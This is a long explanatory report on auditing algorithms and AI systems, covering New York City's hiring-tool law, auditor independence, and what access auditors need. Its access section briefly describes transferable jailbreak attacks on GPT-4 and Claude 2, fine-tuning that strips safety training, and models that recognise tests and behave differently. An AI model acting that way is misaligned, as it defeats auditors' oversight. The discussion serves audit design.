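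3. The actual difference is 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12, or about 1.79 standard errors.
4. A difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce a gap of at least this size about 7% of the time, so this one falls short.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.47 to 1.04, so the data are compatible with both a severe disadvantage for group B and no disadvantage. The sample is too small to tell which is true. An employer who reported only the significance test could say that the audit found no significant bias, while an opponent who reported only the ratio could say that the tool had failed.

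With 200 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. At a very large employer, the two tests can disagree in the opposite direction. If a tool selected 40% of 10,000 men and 38% of 10,000 women, the ratio would pass easily at 0.95, but the difference would be statistically significant. Whoever sets the scope should decide which test counts, and how many applicants it needs, before anyone sees the results. The city doesn't require either decision. It lets auditors use artificial test data when there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department has set no standard for statistical significance or for the test data.

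For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, and compares those shares. This can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them belong to group A, the interview rates are 1% for group B and 9% for group A, a ratio of about 0.11.

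The rule also lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of the City of New York's worked examples, a tool assesses 2,571 people whose sex and race are known. Native American or Alaska Native women are the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. The group has only 17 members, so the auditor could omit its ratio, although the summary would still have to include the group's size, its selection rate and a justification for the omission. Ratios for such small groups are unreliable, and one more selection would have raised this one above 0.8. But omitting them gives the smallest groups the least protection. The example's calculations also exclude another 250 people because their sex or race was unknown.

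### What the law requires after a low ratio

Under the department's guidance, an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.70. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, which has no consequence under the rule.

Besides the ratios, the employer has to publish the date of the audit, the source of the data and the number of people in each group. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the rule doesn't require the employer to provide one.

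Penalties run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer can therefore be fined every day for using an unaudited tool, even if the tool's results are perfectly even across groups, but it complies if it publishes a ratio of 0.33 on time.

The department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to recognise claims based on discriminatory effect, without proof of intent (National Law Review, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). An employer can defend itself by showing that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

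By contrast, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) decided in 2025 to stop pursuing complaints that rest on disparate impact alone, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. Applicants can still sue under federal law themselves, and a published ratio can help their case, so employers with bad results have a reason to conclude that Local Law 144 doesn't cover their tool.

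In Illinois, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 to use AI in employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The Illinois amendments require employers to notify employees about the AI, but not to audit it. New York City's law requires an audit but does not ban AI use that has a discriminatory effect.

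### What happened when people checked

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers during the law's first year of enforcement. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers, more than 370 of them, did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that their tool had too little influence on decisions to meet the definition. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it, so an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse figures didn't publish them.

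The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the December 2025 review, reports that the department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department.

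The 17 were potential problems, not proven violations. Both teams reviewed the same companies, so chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. The Comptroller blamed the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. These would let it question an employer's claim that a tool is outside the law, which it could not do from the published documents alone.

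### Who may change the scope later

New York's definition of a hiring tool changed while the department was writing the rule. The department published a first draft in September 2022 and a second that December, after comments from employers, software developers, law firms and advocacy groups. The second draft revised the definition "to ensure greater focus". The final version broadened the description of the covered technology but also introduced the exemption for groups under 2%. Anyone can trace these changes because the department had to publish each draft and hold hearings, whereas a company and an auditor working under a private contract could make similar changes without a public record.

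An audit's scope can also shift when it relies on another body's rules and those rules change. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a workforce composition report that employers file with the EEOC. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose abolishing the EEO-1, according to Mondaq's *Mandatory Workforce Demographic Reporting Faces Elimination Under EEOC Proposal*. In October it sent a final rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The city's formula should remain in place because it is written into the city's own rule. The categories look less secure, since the law defines them as those that employers are "required" to report. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's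 *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), published before both steps, lists no planned change to the hiring rule.

New York's rule requires a new audit once a year has passed since the last one, but not when the vendor updates or retrains the tool. An annual cycle would suit frontier AI even less, since Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. An audit's scope can address this by naming the changes that require a new test, such as new training data, a new use or a new group of users.

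### HireVue's narrow audit and broad announcement

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants from recorded video interviews. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission over the company's use of facial analysis. In January 2021 HireVue announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue said the audit had concluded that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

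The audit examined one use, ready-made assessments for hiring people early in their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, read the report and disputed HireVue's account of it in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021). He objected that the audit did not look at facial analysis or the prediction of employees' performance, the features that had drawn the criticism. HireVue said at the time that it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments. That is a fair reason not to test it, but it does not help applicants whose faces the software had already analysed.

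Auditing a single product was not improper, and a narrow audit can be more rigorous than a broad one. The problem was that the announcement described HireVue's assessments in general. Anyone could read the announcement, but reading the report required accepting HireVue's legal agreement, so most employers and applicants probably knew only the company's version.

### Signs of a badly drawn scope

A reader can often spot a poor scope without any technical knowledge:

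- The company's announcement names a whole product or the whole company, while the report names one version, customer group or use.
- No possible result would count as a failure, or the auditor chose the pass mark after seeing the data.
- The audit leaves out the feature that people complained about, and the report doesn't say why.
- The company decides whether the audit requirement applies to it and doesn't have to record its reasons.
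- The data come from a period, region or pool of customers that the company selected, with no figures for what it left out.
- The report gives percentages without the number of people behind them.
- The tests stop at the model's output, although the harm depends on what staff or users do next.
- The company can update the product or drop a question without telling the people who rely on the audit.

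Some limits on an audit's scope have innocent explanations. A start-up may have too few applicants for a reliable test, and a company may have good reason to audit its riskiest product first. Such explanations should be easy to write down, and they belong in the report next to the result.

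## Choosing and paying the auditor: what independence requires

A company that can't narrow an audit's scope can still look for a lenient auditor. Accountants have long dealt with this problem and distinguish two kinds of independence. Auditors are independent in fact if nothing biases their judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no tie likely to bias it. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so the rules mostly cover things outsiders can check, such as fees, contracts and past jobs.

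A hidden tie between an evaluator and a developer does harm even if nobody can show it changed a result. The research organisation Epoch AI produced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, cite the discovery that OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers. They argue that such access can invalidate a test even if the company never trains a model on the questions. A developer could, for example, pick whichever version of its model scored best.

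The accountancy profession's international code of ethics lists five threats to independence. AI auditing offers an example of each, though none of these examples proves that an auditor gave way:

- Self-interest: the auditor stands to gain from a favourable finding. Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, agreed to pay Northeastern University $104,465 for an audit of its product in 2020.
- Self-review: the auditor judges work that the auditor helped to produce. Murphy and Cacace helped Facebook draft its census policy and then assessed that policy in their final report.
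- Advocacy: the auditor promotes the client's case. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors, with the auditors, of the academic paper on the pymetrics audit. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, state that the company contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too trusting. The audit firm BABL AI examined pymetrics in BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) and worked for Harver, the owner of pymetrics, again in BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025). Two engagements are hardly a long relationship, but this is how one starts.
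- Intimidation: the client threatens the auditor, openly or not. An auditor who saw how Facebook's communications firm treated Color Of Change might have expected the same.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on paying auditors comes from an experiment with audits of factories' air and water pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. For the plants in the experiment, this meant choosing and paying a private audit firm. The auditors visited in three seasons each year, measured pollution, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

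The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

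The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
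3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not when one would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

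Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants still audited under the old rules, which let the researchers compare both sets of audits with independent readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the repeat checks found 59% of readings above it. The auditors' figures were also suspiciously bunched, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat checks. A figure in that range makes a plant look compliant but not remarkably clean.

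To measure false reporting across all pollutants, the researchers compared how often the auditors and the repeat checks recorded a reading within the limit. Under the old rules, auditors did so 28.8 percentage points more often. The new rules shrank that excess by 23.4 points:

28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 percentage points

The reform therefore removed about 81% of the false reports of compliance. It is unlikely that the experiment had simply attracted more honest auditors, because firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Better incentives overcame most of whatever bias there was in Gujarat, even though the study cites an argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

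Pollution was also lower at the plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audit visits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations below those at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

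The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, which fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when it found readings above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour where plants had reason to fear punishment.

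A second experiment supports this reading. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives preliminary results from increasing government inspections from about two to about four per plant each year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

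### Why the experiment can't credit one element

Every plant under the new rules got randomly assigned auditors, pooled pay and repeat checks together. Separating their effects would have required more groups of plants, each with only some of these measures, and the sample was too small for that. The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated because the bonus began a year later. When it started, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group and the earlier trend. But the researchers did not choose at random who got the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

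The elements probably depend on each other anyway. Suppose a plant offers an auditor a bribe *B*. The auditor would lose an amount *L* if caught, and the chance of being caught is *p*. An auditor who cares only about money refuses the bribe if:

*p* × *L* > *B*

Without repeat checks, *p* is close to zero, and a higher fee only adds to the auditor's profit. If each visit has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten visits has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of facing at least one check. The higher fee then starts to matter because an auditor who is struck off loses more. Assignment matters because, without it, a reputation for leniency brings in clients without anyone having to offer a bribe. Duflo and colleagues make much the same argument without the formula.

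### How far it carries over to software

Software is in one respect easier to recheck than a plant's emissions. Emissions can change within ten days, but a company can preserve the exact model and data that the auditor used, so a second auditor could repeat an impact-ratio calculation in an afternoon.

The bigger difference is in what the auditor can decide. Gujarat's rules fixed the pollutants, the limits and the form of the report, so an auditor who wanted to please a plant had to invent or skip readings. An AI auditor can please a client without lying, by agreeing to a narrow question. A repeat check would then confirm the answer without revealing that the question was too narrow. If a regulator assigned auditors at random but let companies set the scope, I would expect much less improvement than in Gujarat.

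Many AI audits also call for judgement. Two competent auditors can disagree about whether a platform has done enough to protect children, and a third person could not verify either answer as they would a measurement. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore be difficult, and might reward the one who best guessed the other's opinion.

In the first year, 42 firms audited the plants in the sample, and more certified auditors wanted to join the new scheme than it had room for. But an auditor who has to learn a company's internal systems is harder to replace. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this initial learning takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing, it may be better to assign an auditor for longer than a year.

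The experiment also took place under a regulator that shut plants down. New York City's hiring law sets no penalty for a bad impact ratio, so more truthful audits there could change the published numbers without changing the tools.

### What changed in financial auditing after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after concealing its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other services, so an Andersen partner who upset Enron risked losing both fees.

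Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which placed the auditors of public companies under a private non-profit overseer. The overseer decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. The Act also restricted the other services that audit firms could sell to the companies they audited. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, testified that companies should be forced to change audit firms periodically. Congress required only that each firm rotate the lead partner on the audit.

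The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its board, but the company still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Payment seems to matter even in work that is mostly expert judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required payment upfront, so that an agency's current fee would no longer depend on the result, though its chances of future work still might.

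### The European Union's conditions

Article 37(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, sets these conditions for whoever carries out a platform's yearly audit:

- It must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters audited in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
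- It must not have audited the platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee must not depend on the result.
- It must have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, objectivity and professional ethics.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives examples of what counts as another service, including training, software consultancy, maintaining systems, moderating content under contract, and testing compliance for the platform's internal use. Auditing the platform's financial accounts doesn't disqualify a firm. Under these rules, Relman Colfax could not have audited Facebook's civil rights record while helping to develop the company's civil rights training.

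The platform chooses the auditor, pays it and verifies that it is independent. The regulation forbids the platform from influencing the auditor's methods or conclusions, and the auditor must attach the contract to the report. But the audit criteria start from the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is too weak can say so in comments and still find that the platform complies.

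While the law was still a draft, the non-profit Counter Extremism Project (2021) warned that audit firms might give favourable audits to protect their consulting business, and asked for auditing to be separated from consulting. The final law requires this separation for about two years around each audit. But it lets auditors serve for up to ten years, so an auditor can still have an incentive to please the company in order to be renewed, as many as nine times.

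### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides choose the auditor | Hiring someone known to be lenient | Deadlock, or a bland candidate whom nobody objects to | Meta and the states, under the 2026 judgment |
| A regulator assigns the auditor | Shopping for a good result | The regulator may choose badly or be too close to the industry | Gujarat's new rules |
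| Pooled, fixed fees | Rewarding a good result, or paying too little for proper work | Bribes | Gujarat's new rules |
| Ban on fees that depend on the result | An open bonus for passing | The hope of being hired again | Digital Services Act |
| Ban on selling other services | Self-review, and cheap audits that lead to consulting work | Dependence on the audit fee itself | Digital Services Act, Sarbanes-Oxley |
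| Rotation | Familiarity | The next auditor also wants to please, and has to learn the system from scratch | Ten years in the EU, three in Gujarat |
| Public register | Unqualified auditors, and quiet returns by those struck off | The company still picks a name from the list | California's plan for AI auditors |
| Repeat checks | False or careless findings | Questions that the first audit never asked | Gujarat's new rules |

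Rotation and certification look weak when used alone. Gujarat's old rules required both, with a much shorter limit on tenure than the EU's, but auditors still filed false reports on a large scale. A ban on fees that depend on the audit's result is worth having and has almost no drawbacks, but few companies would offer such a fee openly.

Joint selection works best when the company has an opponent who wants a tough audit, such as a state that has sued it. Voluntary audits have no such opponent, and neither do yearly audits required by statute unless a regulator acts as one. For these audits, having a regulator assign the auditor and an industry levy fund the work would address the conflict of interest most directly. The regulator would need to be able to judge auditors' competence. Illinois has taken a less drastic approach by including an independence test in its law on frontier AI developers.

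### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics screened job applicants by having them play twelve online games. For each employer, it trained a model on the games of high-performing staff, typically 50 to 100 of them, then looked for applicants who played similarly. It claimed to deploy a model only if, in testing, every sex and racial group had an impact ratio of at least 0.8, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. In summer 2020 Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, led a team that checked whether the company's code and procedures matched this claim.

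Besides the grant to the university and the limits on editing the findings, the auditors were also protected by keeping their tests secret from the company. Pymetrics could review documents and had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly, but only source code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential. Before he could see the code, Wilson had to promise not to work for any competitor of pymetrics, as he discloses in *Algorithm Audits*. He published that agreement along with the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report.

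Wilson and colleagues write that Northeastern University received all the money before they delivered their findings, so payment could not depend on the result. The contract, however, made the last third due within 30 days of a "Completion Date". Pymetrics may well have paid before it saw the findings, but an auditor who wants this protection should have the contract require full payment before the findings are delivered.

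The auditors found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. They tried to get a biased model through the checks by feeding in manipulated data, and failed. But they also found that the software would not stop a pymetrics data scientist from uploading an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

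Wilson and colleagues accept that taking the company's money raises legitimate concerns about their objectivity. But they argue that if audits had to be unpaid, few academics or journalists could afford to do them, and much of the work would fall on unpaid graduate students. The joint paper has co-authors from the company, but readers can compare it with the original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), which the auditors wrote alone.

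These are decent answers on money and authorship, but the scope is harder to defend. Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups such as Black women. They also left out the company's yearly checks on real applicants and whether the games predicted job performance. Wilson told HR Brew (2022) that pymetrics had passed overall, but that he had not tested the platform's validity. The company's account was less careful: according to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics said it had hired the team to ensure that its tests didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender.

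In May, Fortune (2026) reported on a study of pymetrics that found "clear racial disparities in applicant outcomes". The study doesn't show that the 2020 audit was wrong, because a model could pass pymetrics' pre-launch test and still produce disparities among applicants. The company tested its models on a reference group of past players, built to contain equal proportions of each protected group, and the people who later applied for a particular job could differ from that group. The auditors' contract protected their findings well, but pymetrics had helped to decide what they would examine.

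### Whether strict rules would exclude the experts

Few people can audit a complex AI system, and many of them have worked for the companies that build such systems, or would like to. A rule against every financial tie might leave only auditors who don't understand the systems. Wilson and colleagues raise a version of this worry when they argue against requiring unpaid work.

It has some force, but an audit doesn't need all its expertise in one person. Wilson's team left out the validity of the games partly because, as computer scientists, they weren't qualified to judge it. Adding an occupational psychologist would have fixed that without weakening any independence rule. The EU regulation allows several organisations to share an audit or subcontract parts of it. Each must be independent, but they only need to be competent jointly.

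Low pay for honest work also seems to explain part of the shortage of auditors. The auditors in Gujarat were eager to take work that covered its costs, even though it came with surprise checks. But they were already trained and certified, so their example doesn't show that higher pay would quickly produce experts on frontier models.

A sensible compromise would restrict ties to the result more strictly than past ties to the company. Auditors should never review their own work, accept a fee that depends on a passing result, or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An engineer who left the company three years ago and holds none of its shares is a much smaller risk, provided the report discloses the connection and someone else on the team checks the engineer's work.

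### Proposals for an oversight board

Someone has to enforce all of these rules, which is difficult without agreement on what a competent audit is. In both its 2023 and 2025 audits, BABL AI noted that there were no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms and relied on the standards listed in its own report. A client or regulator who thought such an audit was poor would find it hard to say which rule the auditor had broken.

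Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board because they think industry-led standards lack credibility and fixed standards become outdated too quickly. They note that ChatGPT went through several underlying models and gained image generation in less than a year. A permanent board could keep revising its standards. It would also have auditors examine how a company develops its systems and whether its staff take safety seriously, as aviation regulators do with airlines. Manheim and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting, and acknowledge that regulated industries have sometimes captured the bodies meant to oversee them.

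The accounting overseer created after Enron can also bar and fine auditors. If an AI board had power only over standards, each company could still pick the most accommodating auditor who met them. The board would be closer to what worked in Gujarat if it could repeat a random sample of audits, especially if it could also reconsider their scope. It would need its own experts and funding that the audited companies could not cut off.

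## Access and evidence: what the auditor can see and test

Even an auditor free from company pressure needs evidence. Murphy and Cacace criticised Facebook freely, but they lacked the details to judge its checks for algorithmic bias. The terms of an audit must therefore specify what the company will hand over, and the auditor must disclose in the report what they saw. Otherwise readers can't tell how thoroughly the auditor searched before reporting that they found no problem.

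### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by what the auditor can reach. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer would. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes while handling an input), and can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. Usage logs and interviews with staff fit best in this last group.

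| What the auditor can reach | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries from outside | The product gave harmful answers to these questions | The product never gives harmful answers |
| The model's internals | The model still has a dangerous ability that its safety training hides | Managers knew about that ability before release |
| Training data | The data contain images of child abuse | The finished model can reproduce them |
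| Documents and internal test results | The company had a bad test result before launch | Staff followed the written procedure |
| Logs | How often a recorded event happened to real users | How often harm happened that the company doesn't record |
| Staff | Who made a decision and why, as they remember it | The safeguard they describe works |

More access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, an auditor could have a complete copy of a model and still not know who approved its release.

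### What a clean run of tests can prove

Suppose an auditor puts 300 questions to a chatbot and gets no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor runs 300 tests and finds no failures, the bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A service with a million conversations a day could therefore still give almost 10,000 harmful answers daily. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 tests without a failure, and the same service could still give ten harmful answers a day.

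A computer can easily send 300,000 questions, but people can't read that many answers, so the auditor will probably need software to grade them. If the software catches only half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers doubles. A single failure among the original 300 tests would raise the bound from those tests to about 1.6%.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If an auditor writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times, and all ten versions always pass or fail together, the audit has only 30 independent tests and the bound is nearly 10%.

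The most serious errors come from tests that don't resemble real use. Suppose 80% of conversations are short and never fail, while 20% are long and fail 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. An auditor who tests only short conversations could run 300,000 of them without a failure and report an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times too low. Testing more short conversations would make the report look stronger without correcting the error.

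An auditor who can only send queries has little way of knowing how long real conversations are or what people ask in them. The company's logs can show both, so the auditor may need access to them even to estimate a simple failure rate. Logs won't help if nobody has used the product yet, or if the model recognises a test and behaves differently. An average failure rate also doesn't measure the danger from people who search for a weakness on purpose, since they can repeat a rare failure as often as they like once they have found it.

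### The 2024 argument against relying on queries

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, voluntary outside audits of leading AI systems had, as far as the public knew, given auditors black-box access and limited documentation. Google had told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

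They argued that finitely many queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The 3/*n* rule, for example, works only if the tests are independent and representative. They also pointed out that queries can't separate a model from the filters around it. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because a filter blocked the answer, and in the second case the protection disappears if someone gets round the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

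Auditors with access to a model's internals can use stronger attacks. They can calculate which small changes to an input push the model most strongly towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using open models whose internals anyone could inspect, then found that the same inputs worked on the closed ones. Auditors can also fine-tune a model to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

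Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that auditors could prove the absence of a problem by examining a model's internals. They give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, they argue, this is stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of sample answers. But the classifier may fail because it is too crude to detect the information. They acknowledge that such tools are imperfect, that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models, and that black-box methods, including prompts written by people, are competitive against language models. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access, though this doesn't affect the technical results they cite.

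The paper is best read as an argument about the standards of its time, and regulators have since accepted part of it. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators sufficient access, including to a model's internals where appropriate, but the code doesn't define how much access is sufficient.

### Matching access to risk

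Developers object that deeper access could leak a valuable model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine this risk in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier AI developers, and grouped access into three levels that correspond roughly to black-, grey- and white-box. They rated several types of access against risks such as model theft, tampering and stolen passwords. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access.

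| Type of access | Risks rated high | Suitable safeguards from the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Finding ways round the safety controls | A time limit on attack testing, and agreed rules for reporting weaknesses |
| Reading the internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Analysis in a secure environment that doesn't allow exports |
| Changing the internals | Tampering, removal of safety controls, harmful use, access that outlasts the audit | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment, and passwords that expire automatically |
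| Training data | Rebuilding the model's abilities elsewhere, accidental exposure | Access only to the parts the test needs |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the audit | Hardware security keys, and regular checks on who still has access |

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model as the riskiest kind of access overall, and queries and evaluation results as among the least risky. But auditors need to change the model to fine-tune it, which is one of the best ways to find hidden abilities. This is less risky if the auditor works on a separate copy, because nobody can tamper with the product that way and the company can delete the copy afterwards. The copy could still be stolen, but it never has to leave the company's machines.

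In February 2023, Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. This leak is a good reason not to send out weights, but it doesn't justify refusing to let auditors run tests on a company's own servers.

Google supported the RUSI project. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as "merely indicative". The ratings are useful for deciding which safeguards to discuss first, but they don't measure how often an auditor's access has led to a leak, so a company shouldn't cite them as evidence of that.

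### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook's privacy assessors had the right to inspect the company for years, but they relied heavily on what it told them about itself. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case over Facebook's privacy promises with an order that required a comprehensive privacy programme and an independent audit of it every two years for twenty years (FTC, 2012). Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as the auditor. According to the Daily Herald, the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process.

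Facebook (2015) told the regulator in a letter that nine assertions, backed by 61 controls, defined its privacy programme. A control could be a training course for new staff or a privacy review of a planned feature. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018) on the years 2015 to 2017 states that the assessors started from management's assertion that the programme existed and met criteria specific to the company. For the previous two years, PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018) lists inquiry, observation and inspection as the methods. PwC examined evidence mostly to find out whether the controls Facebook had chosen were in place and working, but those controls could all work and still leave a serious risk uncovered.

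In June 2015, the FTC asked how far the assessment covered companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", and explained that affiliates operating independently were outside the scope. It had tested Facebook's controls only where those businesses used them.

The Cambridge Analytica affair overlapped with two of the assessments. An app collected the data in 2014, when Facebook still allowed this, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). Passing the data to Cambridge Analytica broke Facebook's terms, and Facebook's executives learned of it in December 2015. PwC nevertheless concluded that from February 2015 to February 2017 Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance". MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*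 reports that PwC reached the same conclusion in all three of its assessments under the order.

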